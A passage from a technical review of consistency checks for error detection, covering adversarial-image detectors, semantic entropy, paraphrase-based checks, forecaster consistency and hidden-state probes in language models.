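That conclusion looks optimistic given the results at the moderate setting, where the attack still succeeded 70% or 86% of the time and the consistency score separated altered from ordinary images with an AUROC of only 0.67. An attacker who can try many images would probably accept those results. This was the only attack tested that took the check into account, and stronger ones might succeed more often and be harder to detect.

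The two columns for consistency show why error detection and attack detection need separate measurements. In the high-effort rows, most altered images don't change the network's prediction. Failing to flag them greatly lowers the score for detecting altered images but leads to few wrong answers. Among the altered images, the consistency score still ranked most correct predictions above wrong ones.

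### Why reliable detection is so difficult

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that being able to reject altered images gives a detector only a limited advantage over a classifier. Suppose a detector accepts an original image and classifies it correctly, and either rejects or correctly classifies every version of it altered by at most ε. Then it is possible to build a classifier that correctly classifies every version altered by at most ε/2.

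The classifier works as follows. Given an image that may have been altered by up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts the image, use its answer.
2. If it rejects the image, search all the images within a distance of ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and use the answer for that image.

If the detector is reliable, the search always succeeds, because the unaltered original lies within ε/2 of the altered image. The search may find a different image first, but that image is also within ε/2 of the altered one, so it is at most ε from the original. The detector is reliable for alterations up to ε, so any image it accepts within that distance is classified correctly.

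Error-correcting codes work in a similar way. If valid messages are far enough apart for a receiver to detect a certain number of errors, it can correct about half that many by choosing the nearest valid message.

Nobody could run this classifier in practice, because the search covers far too many images. Tramèr uses it to judge whether published claims are plausible. If a simple detector stopped every alteration of size 8/255, searching with it would produce a classifier that resists alterations of size 4/255. After years of work, the best CIFAR-10 classifier of that kind was about 79% accurate against alterations of that size.

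Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far better than any that existed. The table gives two examples. An altered image that the detector rejects counts as a success in the accuracy figures.

| Detector | Accuracy implied by its results | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, CIFAR-10 | at least 81% | 59% |
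| Feature squeezing, ImageNet | at least 67% | 54% |

Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, but Tramèr treats the results as if they applied to all attacks. Some of the papers claimed less. Xu and colleagues, for example, wrote that they could not rule out a successful attack by someone who knew their settings. The comparison shows that good results against fixed attacks are weak evidence of general protection.

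A detector could still be as good as reported if unlimited computing time made robust classification much easier, so the theorem doesn't prove that the detectors fail. Tramèr considers this unlikely, because the evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Results from methods with mathematical guarantees also fit the theorem closely. One classifier guaranteed 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for alterations up to 4/255, and a separate detector guaranteed 37% for alterations up to 8/255.

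## How are language models checked by varying the question or the answer?

Consistency checks on language models have to compare meanings, because a model can give the same answer in many different words. An image classifier picks from a fixed list of classes, so a check only has to see whether two predictions are the same class. A language model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris". A check that counted these as three different answers would wrongly flag the model as inconsistent.

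The model's own probabilities have the same problem. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose the three answers above have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The model is certain to answer Paris, but none of the three probabilities reaches 0.5, and their entropy is 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities because more token probabilities are multiplied together.

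There are three ways to get answers to compare:

| Check | What changes | Example | What should hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Only the random choice of tokens | Asking for the capital of France ten times | All the answers mean the same |
| Rewording | The wording of the question | Asking which city serves as France's capital | All the answers mean the same |
| Logical consistency | The question itself | Asking for the chance that a team wins a tournament, then for the chance that it survives the group stage | The second chance is at least as high |

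Only rewording the question changes the input while keeping its meaning, as slightly blurring an image does. Sampling several answers doesn't change the input, and logically related questions usually have different right answers.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known sampling check is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested in the journal *Nature*. It has three steps:

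1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false. A language model makes this judgement with the question in view, since "Paris" states nothing on its own.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

With p_c the total probability of the answers in group c,

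semantic entropy = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

If the service that runs the model hides its probabilities, p_c can simply be the share of sampled answers in the group. For example, the cancer drug sotorasib targets a mutated protein called KRAS G12C. Suppose a model names that target in seven of ten answers, KRAS G12D in two and another protein in one. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

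A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The entropy would range from 0 if all ten answers agreed to ln 10 ≈ 2.30 if all ten differed. It depends only on the sizes of the groups, so a model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would also score 0.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They tested three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two sizes of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and mathematical word problems, with 400 test questions of each kind. Some of the questions come with source passages, which the researchers withheld because they made the questions too easy. For each question, the researchers computed the entropy from ten sampled answers and marked a separate answer, generated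 with less randomness, as right or wrong.

Semantic entropy detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy without the grouping step scored 0.691, so grouping answers by meaning added about 0.10. P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when shown its own answer, scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the models' hidden states scored 0.687.

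The grouping step can go wrong. Asked when a television service launched, LLaMA 2 sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The check put these answers in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer.

Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can mention different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims and, for each claim, generated questions that it would answer. They then had GPT-4 answer each question three more times and compared those answers with the original claim. This detected false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was true.

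A later test of semantic entropy on GPT-3.5-Turbo was less favourable, with AUROCs between 0.518 and 0.679 on five question sets. The models, prompts and most of the questions were different, so the drop could have several causes. One weakness of the method is that ten answers can form only 42 combinations of group sizes, so many questions get the same score.

### Rewording the question

That later test comes from Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, who also give a mathematical reason for rewording questions. Let f* be the function that returns the right answer and f the model's approximation of it, and suppose both return a single number. Now move the input by small random steps of size σ, but only in directions that leave f* unchanged. For small σ,

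variance of f / σ² ≈ ‖∇f‖² · sin² θ

where ∇f is the gradient of f (the direction in which it rises fastest) and θ is the angle between the gradients of f and f*. If the right answer is x₁ and the model computes x₁ + 0.5x₂, changing x₂ shouldn't affect the output, but it does, and the variance is 0.25σ². This reveals that the model depends on something irrelevant. However, a model that computes x₁ + 5 has no variance at all and is wrong by 5 on every input.

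Real questions and answers are text, so Song and colleagues measure similarity in meaning instead. Their score, Inv-Entropy, uses nine paraphrases of each question written by ChatGPT. The model answers all ten versions several times. The method then compares every pair of questions and every pair of answers, and divides each similarity by the total for its row. This gives two tables, Pₓ for the questions and P_y for the answers. Combining them estimates the probability qᵢ that version i of the question lies behind its own answer:

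qᵢ = Σₖ P_y[i, k] · Pₓ[k, i]

Inv-Entropy = −Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ

Suppose every version of the question has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0.8 with each of the others. If all ten answers mean the same thing, every qᵢ is 0.1 and the score is 2.30. If no two answers have anything in common, every qᵢ is 0.122 and the score rises to 2.57. The method averages this score over random selections of the repeated answers.

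The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Stated confidence is the number the model gives when asked how confident it is.

| Score | Trivia | Science | Google searches | Multiple choice | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inv-Entropy | 0.788 | 0.740 | 0.703 | 0.780 | 0.695 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.579 | 0.679 | 0.661 | 0.518 | 0.589 |
| P(True), a token probability | 0.604 | 0.522 | 0.559 | 0.474 | 0.571 |
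| Stated confidence | 0.695 | 0.480 | 0.549 | 0.523 | 0.557 |

Inv-Entropy beat P(True) and stated confidence on every question set, but those two methods were close to guessing on most of the sets, so they are weak baselines. LUQ, a stronger method that samples several answers to the original question and compares them with each other, averaged 0.670 to Inv-Entropy's 0.741. When Song and colleagues used only one answer per version of the question, Inv-Entropy's average fell to 0.681. Most of its lead over LUQ therefore depends on asking every version repeatedly, which takes many more calls to the model.

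A program that deletes keywords or swaps them for synonyms, broader terms or narrower terms gave better results than ChatGPT's paraphrases, although some of these edits can change the question's meaning.

Rewording a question can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause errors. They tested it on questions that each target model had already answered correctly, and used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to check that the meaning was the same. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to a single paraphrase in 8.3% of cases, and to at least one of five paraphrases in 17.6%. For DeepSeek-V3 itself, the figures were 46.3% and 60.8%.

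A check that flagged every disagreement would flag all these correct answers as possible errors. Ordinary paraphrases would probably cause fewer false alarms, because Yu and colleagues trained their model to find troublesome wordings. Their test also leaves out questions that the models got wrong at first, so it can't show whether wrong answers change more often than right ones, as error detection requires.

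### Prediction sets with a guarantee

For multiple-choice questions, paraphrases can help produce a short list of options that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, do this with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to set a guarantee for new ones. The steps are:

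1. Write six paraphrases of the question and run the language model on each.
2. Use a small network, trained on labelled questions, to turn the model's hidden state for each paraphrase into probabilities for the options.
3. Average the probabilities over the paraphrases and give each option a score of 1 minus its average.
4. Keep every option whose score is at or below a threshold. The threshold comes from separate calibration questions, about 90% of whose correct answers score at or below it.

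Suppose option A has an average probability of 0.50, B has 0.35 and the others have less than 0.10 each. Their scores are 0.50, 0.65 and more than 0.90. With a threshold of 0.70, the list contains A and B. A long list is a warning that the model's top answer may be wrong.

If new questions come from the same population as the calibration questions, the list contains the right answer at least 90% of the time on average, though not necessarily for every type of question. If users reword the new questions but the calibration questions keep their original wording, this guarantee also requires that paraphrasing a reworded question produce the same wordings, with the same probabilities, as paraphrasing the original.

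Real paraphrasing programs may not meet that condition. In tests with Qwen3-8B, Xin and colleagues set the threshold on original questions, then reworded the test questions. The lists contained the right answer 85.5% of the time on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 87.6% to 93.1% on four other question sets.

The paraphrases did little to shorten the lists. The next table shows averages over the five sets for reworded test questions, each with six options. The last column counts the options that rewording adds to or removes from the list.

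| Method | Right answer in list | Average length | Options that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 91.4% | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Small network trained without paraphrases | 89.6% | 1.37 | 0.20 |
| Small network trained with paraphrases | 90.0% | 1.36 | 0.20 |
| The same network, averaged over six paraphrases | 89.8% | 1.33 | 0.17 |

The small network accounts for about 97% of how much shorter the lists get. Averaging over paraphrases mainly makes the lists more stable, and that effect also depends on the network. When Xin and colleagues averaged the model's own probabilities instead, the share of lists containing the right answer fell to 86.1% and the number of options that changed rose to 0.58.

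The full method was 22.7 to 83.4 times slower than running Qwen3-8B once on each question. On MMLU, when questions were processed one at a time, the time per question rose from 20 milliseconds to 1.6 seconds, mostly because the paraphrases had to be written. Using the small network without paraphrases at the answering stage added no measurable delay, so it is the better choice unless stability under rewording is worth the delay.

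### When the question is ambiguous

Answers can also vary because a question has several valid readings. If a user asks when "the team" won "the championship", a model may answer for one team the first time and another the next. Each answer could be correct for some reading, so the model should ask the user which team they mean. Semantic entropy would be high here, as it would be if the model were guessing.

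When a language model paraphrases an ambiguous question, it usually has to choose one meaning, and its new wording may allow only that meaning. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses small mechanical edits that don't require understanding the question. Its rules swap a word for a dictionary synonym, expand "Who's" to "Who is", or add a neutral opening phrase. Another version of the method edits the words that most affect the model's output.

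One study compared editing a question's most influential words with paraphrasing the whole question using a language model. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered questions about photographs, some of which could refer to more than one object. AUROC measured how well variation in the answers separated these ambiguous questions from clear ones. Editing the influential words scored 0.708. Paraphrasing scored 0.637, no better than the 0.644 from sampling answers to the original question. Using a language model to carry out the fixed rules also lowered their AUROC, from 0.755 to 0.715.

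Even the mechanical edits are unreliable. On one set of text questions with long background passages, the rules scored between 0.50 and 0.63 across three models. Chen and colleagues also examined the mistakes the rules made on the photographs when applied to a larger model, Gemma-3-27B. The rules missed 164 of 540 ambiguous questions, often because the model kept choosing the same object. They also flagged 46 of 180 clear questions, 22 of which asked the model to count something. Counting is hard for such models, so the answers to those 22 questions probably varied because the model made errors.

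A person can't tell from variation alone whether to distrust the answer or clarify the question, but can often tell by reading one answer from each group. If the answers refer to different teams, the question needs clarifying. If they give different years for the same team's only title, at least one of them is wrong.

### Questions whose answers nobody can check

Logical consistency checks can find errors even when nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) starts from a rule that the true answers to several related questions must satisfy. If a model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

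Suppose a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election and gives everyone else together a 70% chance. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. If the candidate's real chance is 50%, the second forecast is wrong. If it is 30%, the first is wrong. If it is 40%, both are. Someone using the forecasts knows not to rely on the pair but has no reason to prefer either number.

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on forecasts of future events. They scored the size of each consistency violation between 0 and 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

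| Check | Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewordings get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts move in the only possible direction over time, as sprint records do | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) · P(B) = P(B given A) · P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

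Randomness in the models' output explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the paraphrase check. Instructing GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite cut strong violations of the negation check to 2.9%, but those of the paraphrase check rose to 17.3% and those of Bayes' rule to 68.6%.

The same method finds mistakes in systems that are better than any human. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win. Fluri and colleagues tried this on 200,000 positions, and the program's rating changed by more than 0.5 in about 180 of them (0.09%). A beginner could recognise these as serious errors without knowing the correct rating.

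Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure violations by the profit that a trader could make from them. If a forecaster prices a one-dollar bet on each of two rival parties at 60 cents, a trader can sell both for $1.20 and pay out at most $1. Their formula for the negation check, where a is the forecast for an event and b the forecast for its opposite, is

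violation = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 add up to 1.10, and forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.90, so both pairs differ from 1 by 0.10. The formula gives 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second, because the same gap matters more near certainty.

Paleka and colleagues applied ten such checks to forecasters built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1 models. Forecasters with fewer violations tended to be more accurate, and for some checks the correlation was above 0.9. This helps in choosing between forecasters before the events happen, but it doesn't identify which of a forecaster's predictions are wrong. They also adjusted one forecaster's answers to make them more consistent. The adjusted forecaster did better on the checks used for the adjustment but not on other checks, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

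Newer models still fail some logical checks. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on equivalent forms of the same logic problems. The model was consistent on 86% of the problems in propositional logic but on only 50% of those with nested negations, such as "it is not true that nobody left". The problems came from templates, so the rates may differ for questions people write naturally.

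In October 2026, Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ_z P(z) · P(X given z)

Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 0.3, and the chance of a late train at 0.5 in rain and 0.1 in dry weather. The overall chance it gives for a late train should be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22. If it answers 0.35 instead, at least one of its four numbers is wrong.

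GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest to obeying the law. Their average gaps were 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, where 0.08 is about the difference between 50% and 52%. Nearly all the models passed simpler checks, such as whether probabilities add up to 1, so those checks now reveal few errors. Longer reasoning didn't help. The most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less consistent ones used 4,400 to 7,200. Potash measured accuracy separately, because a model's probabilities can obey the law and still be wrong. For example, the train forecast of 0.22 follows from the other three numbers even if the real chance of rain is 0.8.

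## Do a language model's hidden states reveal errors that its answers do not?

A language model's hidden states contain some information about errors that its answers don't reveal, but consistency checks recover only part of it. Classifiers trained on answers marked right or wrong usually recover more, without needing to measure consistency.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a series of layers, 32 of them in a small model such as Llama-2-7B. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the vector, which keeps the same number of entries throughout. The vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer, the equivalent of a representation in an image classifier.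 After the last layer, a final matrix converts the hidden state into one logit for every token in the vocabulary.

Outsiders can run these checks only on models whose weights they can download, and most of the tests below used small models that are much weaker than today's best.

### Agreement between layers

The hidden state has the same length at every layer, so one can apply the final matrix to an earlier layer's hidden state as if the model had stopped there. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a latent prediction for each layer without the extra classifiers that Kaya and colleagues had to train for image networks.

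Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, use latent predictions to score answers to true-or-false questions. For a model with L layers,

internal consistency = (earlier layers that agree with the final answer) / (L − 1)

Suppose a nine-layer model answers "False", and its first eight layers predict true, false, true, false, false, false, false and false. Six of the eight agree with the answer, so its internal consistency is 0.75.

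Latent predictions can be badly skewed toward one answer. On one set of logic puzzles, the next-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability above 90% whatever the question. Xie and colleagues therefore compare each layer's probability with that layer's median over the whole set. If the median is 94%, a question at 91% counts as "False". This correction requires a batch of questions, about half of which have the answer "True", so a user with a single question can't apply it.

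In one puzzle, Mistral-7B had to use a list of rules about invented creatures to decide whether Polly, a jompus, is amenable. The right answer is "False". In one attempt, the model followed the rules and reached that answer, with an internal consistency of 0.875. In another, it used a rule that was not on the list, that jompuses are impuses, and answered "True", with an internal consistency of 0.656.

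Xie and colleagues used these scores to weight votes. They had each model write out its reasoning and answer every question 40 times, added up the scores for each answer, and picked the answer with the highest total. For example, four votes for "False" at 0.875 each would total 3.50 and beat five votes for "True" at 0.656 each, which total 3.28. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over four sets of questions. Confidence here is the gap between the probabilities of the top two answer tokens.

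| Model | One answer | Plain vote | Vote weighted by confidence | Vote weighted by internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.6 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 62.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 67.9 | 68.9 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.2 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 76.8 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.6 |

The paper reports gains of 1.8 to 4.9 points, which match the differences between the first and last columns. Much of the gain comes from asking each question 40 times. Weighting the votes by internal consistency added 0.6 to 1.7 points over a plain vote, but only 0.2 to 1.2 points over weighting them by confidence. When the models first split each question into simpler ones, weighting by confidence did slightly better for three of the four models. As with image classifiers, the ordinary output was enough to get most of the benefit.

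Written reasoning also raised accuracy while lowering internal consistency. A low consistency score is therefore a warning sign only when compared with the scores of other answers produced in the same way.

### A layer measure that barely worked

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, tried a related measure on single answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. They took the hidden states at three consecutive layers and calculated their effective rank, which is roughly the number of different directions in which the vectors point. It is 1 if all three vectors point the same way and 3 if they are equally long and at right angles to each other. They repeated this throughout the model's layers and averaged the results. The average stayed close to 1.9 across answers, and its AUROC for detecting errors was only about 0.57.

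This result doesn't contradict the earlier one, because the two methods measure different things. Internal consistency is calculated from the answer decoded at each layer, so a hidden state can change a lot without affecting the score. Effective rank is affected by every change in the hidden state's direction, including changes from processing that the layers do whether the answer is right or wrong. That would explain why effective rank hardly varied.

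The tasks differ too. Three of Xie and colleagues' four question sets are puzzles that contain all the information needed to solve them. On one of these sets, trained probes could read the right answer more accurately from middle layers than from later ones, so the answers read from different layers could differ. Wang and colleagues used open-ended questions, many of them factual. If a model never learned a fact, no layer is likely to contain it, and different layers may yield the same guess.

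The voting test was also easier in that it compared answers to the same question, whereas AUROC requires a score to rank answers to different questions. Nobody has reported both measures on the same questions, so it is unclear how much each difference matters.

Wang and colleagues offer another explanation. They argue that the variation in an answer's hidden states caused by picking tokens at random can hide the variation caused by the model's lack of knowledge. Their derivation depends on how the hidden states would vary across many possible settings of the model's weights, but a deployed model has only one setting, so the argument is suggestive at best.

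### Spread across sampled answers

Effective rank worked much better when Wang and colleagues compared several answers to one question. They sampled ten answers and took the hidden state of each answer's last token at the middle layer. These ten vectors form a matrix. Its singular values σᵢ measure how strongly the vectors extend in each of several perpendicular directions. Then

pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

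effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Suppose all ten vectors have length 1. If they all point the same way, the effective rank is 1. If seven point one way and the other three share a direction at right angles to the first, the nonzero singular values are √7 and √3, so the values of p are 0.604 and 0.396 and the effective rank is 1.96.

Wang and colleagues describe the result as the effective number of distinct meanings, but that is only loosely true. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are fairly close together, yet their effective rank is 1.75. The score is useful for ranking questions, but it doesn't reliably count how many distinct meanings the answers have.

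EigenScore, which Chao Chen and others introduced in 2024, measures the same spread by taking the determinant of the hidden states' covariance matrix. The determinant is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues, and each eigenvalue is the variance in one direction, so a wider spread gives a higher score. The method adds a small constant to each eigenvalue, 0.001 in these tests, because a single eigenvalue of zero would otherwise make the product zero.

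The table gives the average AUROC over four question sets for both scores and for semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and uses only their text and probabilities.

| Model | Effective rank | EigenScore | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.759 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.755 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.774 |

Effective rank had the highest AUROC in 8 of 12 combinations of model and question set, but its average lead over semantic entropy was at most 0.005. The hidden states therefore revealed almost nothing that comparing the answers' meanings didn't. Effective rank was more convenient because, unlike semantic entropy, it doesn't need a second model to judge which answers mean the same thing. It took 9.5 seconds per question, compared with 11.7 for semantic entropy, and generating the answers took most of that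 time for both.

Both hidden-state scores also depend on the answers varying. When Wang and colleagues lowered Mistral-7B's sampling temperature to 0.1, which makes answers vary less, the best version of effective rank fell to 0.677. At that temperature, asking the model whether its own answer was false did better, at 0.703.

### Sensitivity to an added sentence

Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Shaking to Reveal*, compare a model's hidden states before and after a change to the prompt. The original prompt contains a question, the model's answer and a request to judge whether the answer is true. Their method, Sample-Specific Prompting, inserts a "noise" sentence after the answer. This sentence should alter the tone without contradicting anything.

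Luo and colleagues expect a distracting sentence to move correct answers more than wrong ones. This is the opposite of the usual consistency check, such as embedding drift in image classifiers, which treats a large movement as a sign of error. They argue that a model starts out confident in a correct answer, so its confidence can fall a long way. If the model's probability that the answer is true falls from 0.90 to 0.60 for a correct answer and from 0.40 to 0.35 for a wrong one, the correct answer has moved six times as far. They expect hidden states in the middle layers to behave the same way.

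The argument fails for confident errors. A wrong answer that starts at 0.90 has just as far to fall as a correct one.

The method also trains this pattern into the detector. Two small networks learn from 100 labelled answers. One adjusts the noise sentence, and the other, an encoder, converts the hidden states into new vectors. With c the cosine similarity between the encoded vectors before and after the noise, the training penalties are

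correct answer: max(0, c − 0.3)

wrong answer: max(0, 0.7 − c)

If c is 0.5, both penalties are 0.2. Training then pushes c down to 0.3 for correct answers and up to 0.7 for wrong ones. A detector trained with the two labels swapped might work just as well, in which case the direction in which c moves would have no special meaning. Luo and colleagues don't report that test.

The next table gives the average AUROC on four sets of questions. The linear probe learns from the hidden states alone, without the noise sentence.

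| Method | Trained on labelled answers | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | no | 0.619 | 0.595 |
| EigenScore | no | 0.685 | 0.636 |
| Linear probe | yes | 0.717 | 0.680 |
| Sample-Specific Prompting | yes | 0.754 | 0.727 |

The method beat the linear probe by 0.037 and 0.047. It also transferred better in some cases. For example, after training on trivia questions, it scored 0.739 on a reading-comprehension set, compared with 0.671 for the probe.

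These results support the detector more than the theory behind it. Without the encoder, the AUROC on Llama-3 fell to 0.658, below the linear probe's. That version is the closest available test of whether the hidden states of correct answers move more, and it shows only a modest effect. Replacing cosine similarity with straight-line distance also lowered the full method's AUROC, to 0.638.

Someone without labelled answers therefore can't tell in advance whether a large movement is a good or a bad sign. Which it is may depend on whether the model is an image classifier or a language model, or on the change and the layer.

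### Probes trained on labelled errors

A probe learns whatever pattern in the hidden states, or in numbers calculated from them, separates right answers from wrong ones, so using one doesn't require a theory about what should stay the same.

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained such classifiers for six models. One kind used the hidden state of the first token of the answer, at a single layer. Another used the logit lens at every layer to calculate four kinds of features:

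- the entropy of the layer's token probabilities
- the rank of the token that the model finally produced
- whether that token was among the layer's most likely ones
- the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of that token's probability

The table compares their AUROC on trivia questions with that of the models' stated confidence.

| Model | Stated confidence | Hidden state, best layer | Logit-lens features |
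|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.783 | 0.647 | 0.790 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.512 | 0.631 | 0.847 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.537 | 0.647 | 0.835 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.592 | 0.616 | 0.747 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.736 | 0.774 | 0.826 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.687 | 0.735 | 0.812 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that internal signals predict correctness with about 75% accuracy. The AUROC is more informative, because when a model is usually right, a detector can reach high accuracy by approving every answer. Gemma answered 73.5% of the test questions correctly, so such a detector would have been 73.5% accurate, compared with 77.4% for the logit-lens classifier.

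Some of the logit-lens features resemble internal consistency, because an early layer that gives the final token a high probability supports the answer. But the classifier can also detect errors without comparing layers, for example by learning that high entropy at the last layer often accompanies a wrong answer. Final-layer entropy and cross-entropy, which both measure ordinary confidence, were its most important features for every model.

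For all six models, classifiers that used only the earlier layers had a higher AUROC than classifiers that used only the final layer. This is good evidence that the final output leaves out useful information. It is weaker evidence that checking consistency between layers helps detect errors, because the earlier layers supply many more features, and the classifier may use them in other ways.

A hidden state from one token at one layer predicted errors better than chance for every model, even though it contains no comparison between layers, answers or prompts. The hidden state might reflect how obscure the question is, or what kind of answer the question calls for. To show that consistency is the signal, researchers would have to add a measure of agreement to a probe that already had the same hidden states and confidence scores, and find that the probe predicted errors better.

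A recent probe detects errors from attention alone. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far each attention head's weights are from an even spread over the earlier tokens. (An attention head is one of several units in a layer that do this weighting separately.) With T tokens and H the entropy of the weights,

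divergence = ln T − H

Van Dijk's probe needs only one answer, because it measures how concentrated the weights on tokens are rather than whether several answers agree. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 on four tokens give a divergence of 0.45, while equal weights give 0. A probe trained on these divergences had an AUROC of 0.78 for Mistral-7B on questions that require combining several facts. Published figures for the same model and dataset are 0.70 for semantic entropy and 0.68 for EigenScore, though neither method uses labels.

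How well a probe detects errors also depends on which token it is applied to. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that information about errors is concentrated in the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, a probe had an AUROC of 0.85 on the last of these tokens and 0.71 on the last token of the response. The best AUROC from the output logits was 0.75.

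They also used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. This raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried, so the hidden states contained information about correctness that the model's usual choice of answer didn't reflect.

The information that hidden states carry about errors is partly specific to the task. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it rarely did better than the output logits alone. It carried over best between tasks that need similar skills, such as different kinds of factual recall. A probe that a hospital trained on trivia questions could therefore be little better than the logits at detecting errors in medical answers.

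### Searching for truth without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) tries to find a probe for truth using logical consistency instead of labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The method has four steps:

1. Write each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
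2. Run the language model on both versions and record the hidden states.
3. Subtract the average hidden state of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could simply learn to recognise the last word.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each hidden state into a probability that the text is true.

With p⁺ the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability for the "No" version, training minimises the average of

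(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If both probabilities were 0.5, the total would be 0.25. The probe's final answer averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.85 in the first case.

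The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", because it is zero both when the probe gives every true version 1 and every false version 0 and when it does the opposite. In their tests, Burns and colleagues picked whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for a bias towards one answer. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt than the models' answers were. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

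In another test, closer to error detection, Burns and colleagues placed several wrongly answered questions before each new one to make the models imitate the mistakes. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of the CCS probe on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A disagreement between the probe and the model's answer could therefore warn that the answer may be wrong.

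### Truth is not the only consistent feature

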